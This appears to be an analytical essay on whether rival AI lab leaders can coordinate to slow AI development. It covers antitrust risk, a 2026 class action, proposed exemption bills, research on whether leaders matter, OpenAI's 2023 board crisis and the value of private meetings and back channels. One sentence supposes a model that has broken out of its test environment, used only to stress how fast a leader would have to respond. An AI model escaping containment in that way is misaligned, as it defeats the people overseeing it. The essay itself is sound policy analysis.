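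A European case shows what kinds of cooperation between rivals can be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. The companies' engineers had met regularly, and the companies had agreed that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to the engineers' other joint work, such as designing a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A shared safety test for AI models resembles the work on the filler neck. A shared limit on capabilities looks more like the illegal agreement, although its purpose would be to reduce harm to the public, while the carmakers' agreement increased it.

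American courts may disregard that difference in purpose. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers, but a lab's lawyers can't rely on that.

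The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead's paper ranks four versions that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Design | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to stop certain work when an outside test finds a dangerous capability | High, because a court may condemn it automatically |
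| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, which can tell them all to stop if one lab's model fails | Intermediate, because one lab's failure still halts its competitors |
| Pausing requirement | A law orders the labs to stop | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Voluntary pausing is the legally safest form of coordination without a new law, but it relies most on what leaders believe about each other. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would reduce the need for personal trust, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. Even a private conversation that led one leader to think a rival was 80% likely to slow down, rather than 50%, could become evidence in court if both labs then slowed down.

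OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that was close to AGI has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But "assisting" the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement that removed one of them from the market.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the alleged injury as a loss in the value of AI subscriptions. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages.

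The complaint relies on what the leaders said in public that month, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as proof that he knew the risk. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the plaintiffs call this proof of intent. The complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and under the automatic rule it wouldn't matter whether they had.

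Saying everything in public is not a complete defense, as the cinema case shows. The plaintiffs' harder task is to show what the labs agreed to do. Altman specifically promised to match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which alone doesn't make ChatGPT worse. His support for pacing was more general. The plaintiffs will also need evidence that the products improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. Their best lead may be a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported him saying that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can demand records of that work.

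The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether it can go forward. But even a weak antitrust claim can frighten a company. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a jury decides that a slowdown made the service 5% less valuable for a year. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. American law also lets plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy, so a small lab that joined a pause could have to pay Google's share as well as its own.

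The plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. An antitrust suit over such requests would be unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the lobbyists want to hurt their competitors.

### Whether the labs need permission

According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the antitrust waiver Amodei wants would only require governments to permit the talks, not take part in them. Amodei and Altman could both be right about whether the labs need a waiver, since they may have different kinds of coordination in mind. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a binding pause without a waiver would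 carry serious legal risk.

Fear of antitrust law also seems to discourage milder cooperation. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not SpaceXAI. He testified that its members had been very cautious even in discussing how to spot distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. They had not discussed how to counter it, although they face the same threat and have strong commercial reasons to talk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) calls antitrust fears a central reason that labs don't collaborate more on safety, and personal rivalries only a possible additional one. It was written by people who had advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law, so they had some interest in blaming the law.

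That bill, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would create an exemption. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports it and said in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that developers would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The exemption would be a useful test of whether the law is what stops labs from sharing warnings. If they still didn't share them, their leaders' relationships or their commercial interests would be the more likely obstacle.

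By mid-November, the government had neither enacted an antitrust exemption nor issued official guidance. Schiff and Banks introduced their bill in July. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it had not become law. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since asked for views on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those urging the agencies to include AI safety in it.

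The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, but he is skeptical of the labs. He questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a blunter reaction from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they too proposed a structure for safety talks.

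Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several suggested that the Justice Department could review specific proposals and say whether it would object. The labs would get an answer about an actual plan, but such reviews often take months. Guidance also wouldn't have stopped the Buist lawsuit, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. An American waiver wouldn't protect the labs in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

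### Supervised agreements and the risk of capture

Supporters of safety agreements reply that these can be narrow, published and supervised, and that Gary's dinners were none of those things. Schiff and Banks's bill is a detailed attempt to meet these conditions. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, loss of control over AI and theft by hostile countries. Companies could share information about these risks or jointly delay AI because of them. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other motives played at most an insubstantial part. Before any joint delay, they would have to describe the risk and the extent of the restriction to the Justice Department.

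The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has weaker rules on publication and supervision. Companies must notify the department but need not wait for its approval, and the Act sets no time limit on delays. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies to sharing information but not to joint delays, for which the main protection is the requirement that safety be the exclusive purpose. The department must also keep the notices from the public, so a start-up or customer harmed by a delay might never hear of it.

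Some secrecy is justified because a notice could describe a weakness that hackers might use. But the department could withhold the technical details and still publish who had agreed, for how long and on what general grounds. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes a different change to the law, which would address most of these gaps by allowing restrictions on output only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

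Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, would remain a risk. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI labs are well placed to do this because they know far more about their models than any official does. A government lawyer would find it hard to dispute a lab's claim that a new model was too dangerous to release, or that only the largest labs could handle such models safely.

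Publication and formal procedures don't always prevent this. In 1980 a private American association was about to approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, in its widely used safety code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. Their concern that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes was arguable, and the vote took place at the annual meeting under the association's normal rules. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that this process did not shield the steel companies from an antitrust claim. The plastic manufacturer eventually won damages, but it had waited eight years, and AI companies could release several generations of models in that time.

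Supervision makes blatant abuses less likely, such as discussing prices or making secret agreements not to poach each other's staff. It does much less to stop established labs from setting a safety threshold that favors them. The risk of capture is small for shared warnings, which exclude nobody, and largest for a pause. A pause may fail if newcomers are exempt, but including them protects the leading companies from competition. A supervisor could reduce that protection by making the leading labs stop first and letting newcomers continue up to a fixed level of capability, but someone would still have to choose the level.

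The objection about legitimacy applies even if nobody profits. However well lab leaders get on, they have no public mandate to decide how quickly a technology that affects everyone should arrive. One of the Chamber's experts wanted binding rules set in advance instead of agreements between companies. A law requiring a pause would remove most of the antitrust problem and give voters some say, though the labs would lobby over its terms. But in September the American government opposed any slowdown. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years may therefore prefer a private agreement to none, while those who think the danger is distant or exaggerated have little reason to risk a cartel.

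## Do individual leaders and their temperaments change outcomes?

An agreement between lab leaders can slow AI only if the leaders can change what their companies do. Researchers use the term "leader effect" for the part of an outcome that would have been different with someone else in charge.

The effect of individual leaders is hard to measure because they don't get their jobs at random. A company that wants to expand hires an ambitious chief executive, and when it expands, people credit the executive. Voters tend to re-elect presidents in good times, so presidents who last can look better at managing the economy than they are. The problem is worse with AI labs because several of the leaders founded the companies they run. Anthropic was founded by a group of people who were worried about AI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, has led it ever since. We can't tell from its record how much of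 its caution comes from him and how much it would have had under any of his co-founders.

### Leaders who died in office

One way around the problem is to study leaders whom chance removed from office. In *Do Leaders Matter*, Jones and Olken (2005) identified 57 national leaders since 1945 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and whose countries had usable growth data. Heart disease was the most common cause, and several leaders died in plane crashes. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, which may happen because a country is already in trouble. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after.

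They tested whether growth changed by more after a leader died than it normally does from one five-year period to the next. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than usual. The average change was close to zero, as they expected, since good leaders die as well as bad ones.

This figure gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Let *θ* be the extra annual growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, *σ* the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, and *T* the number of years in each period. If a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, replacing a leader multiplies the usual variance by 1 + *Tθ*²/*σ*². Setting this multiplier to 1.31, with *T* = 5 and *σ* = 6 percentage points, gives a *θ* of about 1.5 percentage points a year. After a decade under the better leader, a country would be about 16% richer than under an average one.

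Almost all the effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, *θ* was about 2.1 points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The evidence was strongest for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders matter where institutions are weak. If companies work the same way, Musk and Zuckerberg should have more personal influence on their labs than chief executives whom a board can dismiss have on theirs.

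Other economists disagree about democracies, and it is much harder to tell which leaders are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth and found that few had a statistically significant one. It is harder still to show that a particular lab would be safer under a particular person, because the lab has usually had only one or two leaders and there is no agreed measure of safety.

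Decisions about war are closer to decisions about coordination than economic growth is, because they involve a rival. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after the 57 deaths, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed one. In a later paper, *Hit or Miss* (2007), they compared successful assassinations with failed attempts, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Hitler survived a bomb in 1939 because bad weather made him leave a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. Of 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, 59 succeeded. Small conflicts intensified after successful attempts compared with failed ones, and there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner. Who is in charge can evidently affect whether a country fights, though not in a consistent direction.

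This method detects a leader effect only if the successor differs from the predecessor. If Google's approach to safety stays the same after Hassabis, that may only mean it picked a successor who thinks like him.

### Chief executives

Researchers can also study leaders' effects by following executives who change companies. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked about 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms. They first adjusted each firm's behavior for its lasting characteristics, its current size and finances, and the year. Then they checked whether the remaining differences in behavior followed managers from one firm to the next.

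Individual managers often changed outcomes at their firms. A manager at the 25th percentile for acquisitions made about 0.5 fewer a year than expected, and one at the 75th percentile made about 0.4 more, at firms that averaged 0.7. For return on assets, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about six percentage points. The changes mostly began after the manager arrived, which suggests that managers weren't just joining firms that were already changing.

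But a board that has decided to buy other companies will look for an executive who likes buying companies. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that firms don't choose executives at random, and said that they were not estimating a causal effect. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested this by separating departures that the board had probably not planned from the rest. An earlier version of their work, which appears in Small's *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), used 8,615 firms and counted deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements as unplanned. Investment, debt and profitability changed no more than usual after unplanned departures. After other departures, firms changed course unusually sharply, and more so when they had more candidates to choose from. This suggests that executives do have styles, but that a new style appears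 mainly when the board has looked for one.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, raised a more basic objection. A firm's good years tend to cluster, as do its bad ones, so whoever is in charge during a good run will look talented even if executives make no difference. To account for this, they shuffled the order of each firm's chief executives while keeping the length of every term the same. If the executives matter, their real terms should fit the firm's ups and downs better than the shuffled ones do.

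They applied this test to nearly 600 large American firms from 1970 onward, using nine of Bertrand and Schoar's outcomes. They found a statistically significant leader effect on only one, the amount of cash the firm held. Nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. They did find leader effects elsewhere with the same method, attributing about 24% of the variation in economic growth within countries to national leaders, which is very close to Jones and Olken's result, and between 21% and 30% of the variation in winning to the coaches of American sports teams.

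This seriously challenges the view that chief executives generally steer their companies, and it fits the argument that competition leaves them little choice. It is less conclusive about AI labs. Berry and Fowler did not test acquisitions or research spending, which are closer to the choices that lab leaders make, and Bertrand and Schoar had found some of their largest effects in acquisitions. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, have since reported that managers who change firms also bring a characteristic exposure to market-wide risk with them. Berry and Fowler also point out that executives might matter a great deal but resemble each other, because boards hire and reward them in similar ways. That resemblance may not extend to AI labs, since no board hired Musk to run xAI and several of the other founders would not have emerged from an ordinary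 hiring process.

### Temperament, measured from a distance

Leaders could also affect the outcome of a crisis even if they have little effect in an average year. If two labs are each waiting for the other to back down, the result may depend on how their leaders handle pressure or feel about looking weak. Political scientists have studied this in heads of state, though usually without personality tests, because few heads of state agree to take them.

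In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders are more willing to use force to prove their country's resolve if they are high in self-monitoring, the tendency to watch how others see you and adjust your behavior to make a better impression. To measure this trait in American presidents from Harry Truman to George W. Bush, she asked 68 historians to fill in a standard questionnaire about the president each had studied. To keep a president's wars from influencing the answers, she asked the historians to describe him as he was before he took office and tried to keep them from guessing what she was testing.

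*Self-Monitoring, US Presidents, and International Crises* reports that presidents who scored high on self-monitoring took part in nearly twice as many military disputes as those who scored low, and started nearly twice as many, even after controlling for domestic and international conditions. The chapter calls the trait a significant predictor of using force to show resolve. But the data cover many disputes and only 11 presidents, so a few unusual men could produce the whole pattern.

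Yarhi-Milo therefore also ran survey experiments on 2,000 American adults and a representative sample of Israeli Jews, which she describes in *Microfoundations*. The results were nearly identical in the two countries. Concern for image made the most difference among people who were otherwise doubtful about using force, presumably because hawks already had enough reasons to fight. The participants were not responsible for anyone's life, so the experiments are better evidence of how people think than of what presidents will do.

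Reviewers of the book in *Roundtable XI-10* (Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues, 2019) admired the evidence but found gaps in it. None of the presidents was a hawk who cared little about image, so the data can't show how such a person would behave. The theory also predicts different behavior when little is at stake, but the record of disputes doesn't separate trivial issues from vital ones. Kenneth Schultz objected that nobody in the field knows how to combine its competing explanations. Researchers could attribute Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam to his Southern background, his beliefs about foreign threats, his limited experience of combat or his concern for image, and each explanation has studies behind it.

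In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,000 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Biography is easier to measure than personality because there are records of who served in an army. They found that leaders who had served but never fought were among the most likely to start military conflicts, as were former rebels. This may be because military training makes force seem normal and combat teaches people the harm it does. But armies don't recruit at random, and revolutionaries often come to power in countries that already have enemies, so the experience itself may not be the cause.

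John Harden measured narcissism in U.S. presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush, using existing expert ratings of traits such as assertiveness and lack of modesty. He argues in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020) that more narcissistic presidents prefer to take on high-status countries, and to do it without allies. In later work he found that the eight presidents with above-average scores spent an average of 613 days at war, compared with 136 for the other 11. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon both scored near the top, so Vietnam alone accounts for much of the gap. Historians may also remember a president as vainer than he was because they know he kept a losing war going.

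The study closest to the AI industry is *It's All about Me* (2007), in which Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick scored 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies on public signs of self-importance. The signs were the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, how prominently company press releases featured them, how often they said "I" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Each sign could have another explanation (a publicity department might choose the photograph, for example), but executives who showed one sign tended to show the others.

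The companies of high scorers changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results varied more but were no better or worse on average. In 2011 Chatterjee and Hambrick added that, when deciding how much risk to take, such executives paid less attention to their company's recent results and more to praise in the media. If this is also true of AI companies, it matters more there than in ordinary software, where bad results mostly hurt shareholders. But boards that want bold moves may pick self-important executives, which is the same selection problem as before.

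These studies describe tendencies in groups and are a poor guide to any one person. A rival who judges from interviews that a lab leader is too vain to keep a bargain would be using a weaker version of the historians' method, and would have a stake in the answer. The leader's behavior when an earlier agreement became inconvenient is better evidence.

### What another president might have done in 1962

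The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous example used to argue that a leader's temperament matters. On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers at first favored an air strike, and the military chiefs wanted a large one followed by an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane on October 27 and killed its pilot, he held back the retaliation his advisers had planned. The next day, after Kennedy had secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

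An invasion would have been more dangerous than the chiefs knew. About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons for use against a landing.

The obvious comparison is with Nixon, who lost the 1960 election by about 0.2 percentage points. Nixon later said that after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, he had advised Kennedy to find a legal pretext and invade Cuba. That doesn't show that he would have bombed the missile sites as president, because his election would have changed much else by 1962 and he would not have been in Kennedy's exact position. If he had followed his own advice in 1961, there might have been no friendly government in Cuba to accept the missiles. Khrushchev might also have judged Nixon differently and never sent them.

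The advisers give a better comparison, because they faced the same crisis with the same intelligence and still disagreed. Their disagreement is good evidence that the situation did not determine the choice, but weaker evidence of what any of them would have done as president. An adviser can recommend a strike knowing that someone else must order it, and several changed their minds during the week.

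Kennedy leaned toward an air strike on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, but then changed his mind. He said that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within 24 hours. With less time, he might have started a war, so his temperament can't fully explain the outcome. He was able to keep the discovery of the missiles secret for nearly a week while he thought. A lab leader whose model has just broken out of its test environment may have only hours, so the leader's first instinct and any procedure for halting the model would both matter more.

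### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as CEO, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. By Monday morning Microsoft had offered both men jobs running a new AI group, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees later signed a letter threatening to join them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

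The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft supplied the computing power and much of the money, and its offer to hire the staff meant that they could leave together and continue the same work. The employees also had financial reasons to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft and that some felt pressure from colleagues to sign. The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, but the directors could not risk testing it.

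As concessions, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. By then, three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board, including Sutskever, who had regretted the decision within days and signed the employees' letter. The attempt to constrain Altman therefore left him with a board less likely to try again.

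The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a contest between safety and money. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The outside investigation attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Both accounts can be true, since directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

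The board's choice of replacement is better evidence of how much a cautious leader could have changed. Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, became interim chief executive on Sunday night. Two months earlier he had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two. On taking the job, he assured people that the board supported selling OpenAI's models and said he would not have accepted otherwise. He held the job for about two days, too short a time to show whether he would have slowed anything, but he evidently thought he had to promise continuity before he could start.

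The directors also considered a more drastic change, the merger with Anthropic under Amodei. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders on the Saturday, and that he was unhappy about the idea while his colleagues were much more open to it. He said the merger failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. He did not remember which side made first contact.

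A merger with Anthropic would have put two of the leading labs under one chief executive, so they would no longer have had to trust each other to slow down. It would also have come close to the help for another lab that OpenAI's charter had once promised, though it was unclear which lab would be helping the other. But in 2019 Microsoft had secured the power to block mergers, and Anthropic had recently taken money from Amazon and Google, two of Microsoft's main competitors. The employees who would not accept Shear were unlikely to accept Amodei, whom many of them knew as the man who had led a walkout. If the merger had gone ahead anyway, Altman and most of the staff might well have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, leaving as many labs racing as before and a new grievance between two of them.

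The episode gives a rival reasons both to rely on a promise from Altman and to doubt it. He was much harder to remove than OpenAI's legal documents implied, so a board vote was less likely to end a commitment he had made. But he survived because the staff and Microsoft wanted him, and they might not have fought as hard for a leader who had just agreed to hold back the company's next model. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition suggests that employees' views may have shifted since then, though an employee would lose far less by signing it than from a slowdown at their own company.

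## What private meetings and back channels can establish

A rival who is unsure whether to trust Altman's word could ask to meet him and judge in person. Heads of state put great weight on such meetings. *The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) argues that political leaders treat their own impressions of each other as evidence of sincerity, alongside the actions scholars usually study, which an insincere leader would be unlikely to take. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, a later book by Yarhi-Milo describes leaders who trust what they saw in a one-on-one meeting and ignore their own experts' assessments, though this doesn't show that they judge sincerity well.

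### Judging sincerity in person

One of Hall and Yarhi-Milo's main examples is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister. On September 15, 1938, he flew to Germany to discuss Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister Ida that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but thought he was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". The two men met twice more that month. At the last meeting, in Munich, Britain and France let Germany take the territory, and Hitler said he wanted no more. German troops occupied Prague the following March.

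The political scientist Marcus Holmes thinks leaders are nevertheless right to value meetings. His *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013) bases this argument on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else act. He thinks people who meet in person partly simulate what is going on in each other's minds, which they can't do by telephone or email. His book *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) includes Munich among its cases and argues that meetings can expose aggressive intentions as well as confirm peaceful ones.

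Chamberlain's letter gives this some support, because he did notice the ruthlessness. But he discounted it, perhaps because he badly wanted to avoid a war. An ability that fails when the observer hopes for a particular answer isn't much use to a leader who wants a deal. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much mirroring helps people understand intentions, as opposed to movements. In William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, Holmes says only that the clues can be accurate "under certain conditions". The same article describes how President George W. Bush met Vladimir Putin in 2001, said he had got a sense of Putin's soul and called him trustworthy. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, later said that the president had trusted Putin naively.

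Experiments suggest that these mistakes are common. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from true statements without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of the true statements as true, but only 47% of the lies as lies. Hearing a speaker helped more than watching one, so a leader may learn little from a rival's face. People also tended to regard whoever they were talking to as honest. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked deceptive, so a sincere leader with a company at stake may seem dishonest. Police officers and judges do no better than students, and people who are confident in their judgment are no more accurate than people who aren't.

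Most of these experiments involve strangers telling lies of little consequence. Outside the laboratory, people have time to check what they are told. In 2002 the communication researcher Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered that someone had lied to them. Most had learned the truth from other people or from physical evidence, often much later, and very few had caught the liar by watching how they behaved. Amodei's complaints about Altman fit this pattern, since two of the main ones concern a customer list and a contract clause.

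Predicting whether someone will cooperate seems easier than catching a lie. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had volunteers talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other for money. In one version, they could promise to cooperate, but they made their choices in private. Each player also predicted what the other two would do. Overall, players cooperated 74% of the time and defected 26% of the time. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were right 57% of the time. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main parts of the experiment three times, reanalyzed all the known replications and confirmed that people can predict these choices better than chance.

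Meeting each other made the volunteers only slightly better at predicting who would cooperate. They were right about 76% of the time, and someone who had met none of them would have been right 74% of the time by predicting that everybody would cooperate.

These figures can give a rough idea of how much one meeting should change a leader's opinion. In the assurance game, a lab needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pace. Suppose a leader starts out 50% sure, and the rival's promise seems honest. In Bond and DePaulo's data, 61% of true statements seemed honest, but so did 53% of lies. The leader's confidence should therefore rise to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.53), or about 54%. The table shows the same calculation for other impressions and for a leader who starts much more suspicious. The calculation assumes that chief executives read each other about as well as the volunteers did.

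| Impression after the meeting | Confidence if it was 50% before | Confidence if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's promise seemed honest | 54% | 11% |
| The rival's promise seemed dishonest | 45% | 8% |
| The rival seemed likely to cooperate | 60% | 14% |
| The rival seemed likely to defect | 21% | 3% |

The top two rows use the lie-detection figures, and the others use those of Frank and his colleagues. By Frank's figures, a bad impression is much more informative than a good one. An impression that a rival will defect should cut a leader's confidence in the rival's cooperation from 50% to 21%, whereas an impression that the rival will cooperate raises it only to 60%, too low to justify pacing. A second, independent impression just as favorable would raise it to 69%. But repeated meetings with the same person, like Chamberlain's three with Hitler, aren't independent, because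 someone who can fool you once can probably do it again.

Altman and Amodei probably belong in the right-hand column. Working together for more than four years lowered Amodei's trust because it gave him more chances to compare what Altman said with what he later found. A pleasant dinner might raise his trust from 10% to 14%. Amodei could still be wrong about Altman, but correcting that would take new evidence about how Altman behaves, which a dinner wouldn't provide.

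Conversations can also make things worse. On June 17, 2025, President Trump called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and boasted that he had "solved" India's recent military conflict with Pakistan. The call led to a rupture, as Clinton and Yarhi-Milo (2025) recount in *The perils of getting too personal in foreign policy*.

### Signals and indices

If faces and voices are poor evidence, a leader needs evidence that a dishonest rival would find harder to fake. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or gesture that an honest actor and a liar can both make easily. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile, describes an index as evidence of how an actor will behave that is too difficult to fake, or too much a part of what the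 actor is. Other scholars' "costly signals" are closer to Jervis's indices, because the sacrifice they require makes them believable.

A chief executive's statement that pacing is in everyone's interest is a signal in this sense, since an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. How a lab uses its computing power is closer to an index, because it can't train a much larger model without running a great many chips for weeks or months. Anthropic's huge computing commitments are better evidence that it expects to keep growing than anything Amodei might say in private, although the company could use those chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

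Leaders often treat a rival's manner as an index because they assume nobody can completely control their face and voice. The lie-detection results suggest that most people can control them well enough to deceive. Better indices can also mislead once a lab knows what its rivals are watching. If competitors judge a lab's restraint by its release dates, it can delay a release and keep training. If they watch its data centers, it can rent capacity elsewhere.

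A private meeting can still help leaders find better evidence. They can ask each other which measurements they would accept as proof of a slowdown, and which they would refuse to share because they reveal how a model works. They don't need to trust each other to discuss this. But Holmes points out that meeting someone also lets them judge your intentions, so a leader who wants to keep plans hidden may prefer to send a deputy.

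### How back channels work

Governments have a lot of experience exploring deals with people they distrust. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) defines a back channel as secret communication between the leaders of opposing groups that is meant to help settle a conflict. The leaders may talk directly or through go-betweens. *Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) distinguishes this from "Track Two" diplomacy, in which people without an official mandate try to improve relations but cannot make commitments for either side. Two safety researchers from rival labs who compare notes at a conference are closer to Track Two, unless their chief executives sent them.

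Pruitt heard an example from an official who bought equipment for NASA. When formal talks with a contractor deadlocked, the contractor's negotiator suggested that he and his NASA counterpart go for coffee. They talked in the NASA negotiator's office instead. The NASA negotiator asked what it would take to agree, the contractor's negotiator suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on a figure he thought his own side would accept. Neither could easily have done this in front of his team, because almost any concession hurts somebody at the table.

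People also talk about different things when they have no audience. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians, compared them with the official talks in Washington at the same time. He thought the delegates in Washington spent almost all their time blaming each other, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of theirs negotiating. Egeland had a stake in the comparison, but negotiators on both sides gave similar accounts.

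Back channels also let leaders make trial offers, which both sides understand will lapse if the other isn't interested. A negotiator who makes a concession in formal talks can't easily take it back. Suppose a lab would delay its next model if a competitor did the same. If its leader says so publicly and the competitor refuses, investors and employees have learned that the company was willing to wait. A refusal in private would do the company much less harm.

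If the talks leak, leaders can also deny them by saying the reports are mistaken or the go-between had no authority. This lets them explore peace while sounding as hostile as ever. Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), kept making fiery speeches while secretly communicating with the British government. Wanis-St. John thinks this protection explains much of the appeal of back channels, because leaders can't be sure how much starting talks will hurt them, what the other side really wants, or whether opponents will sabotage a deal or the talks will succeed.

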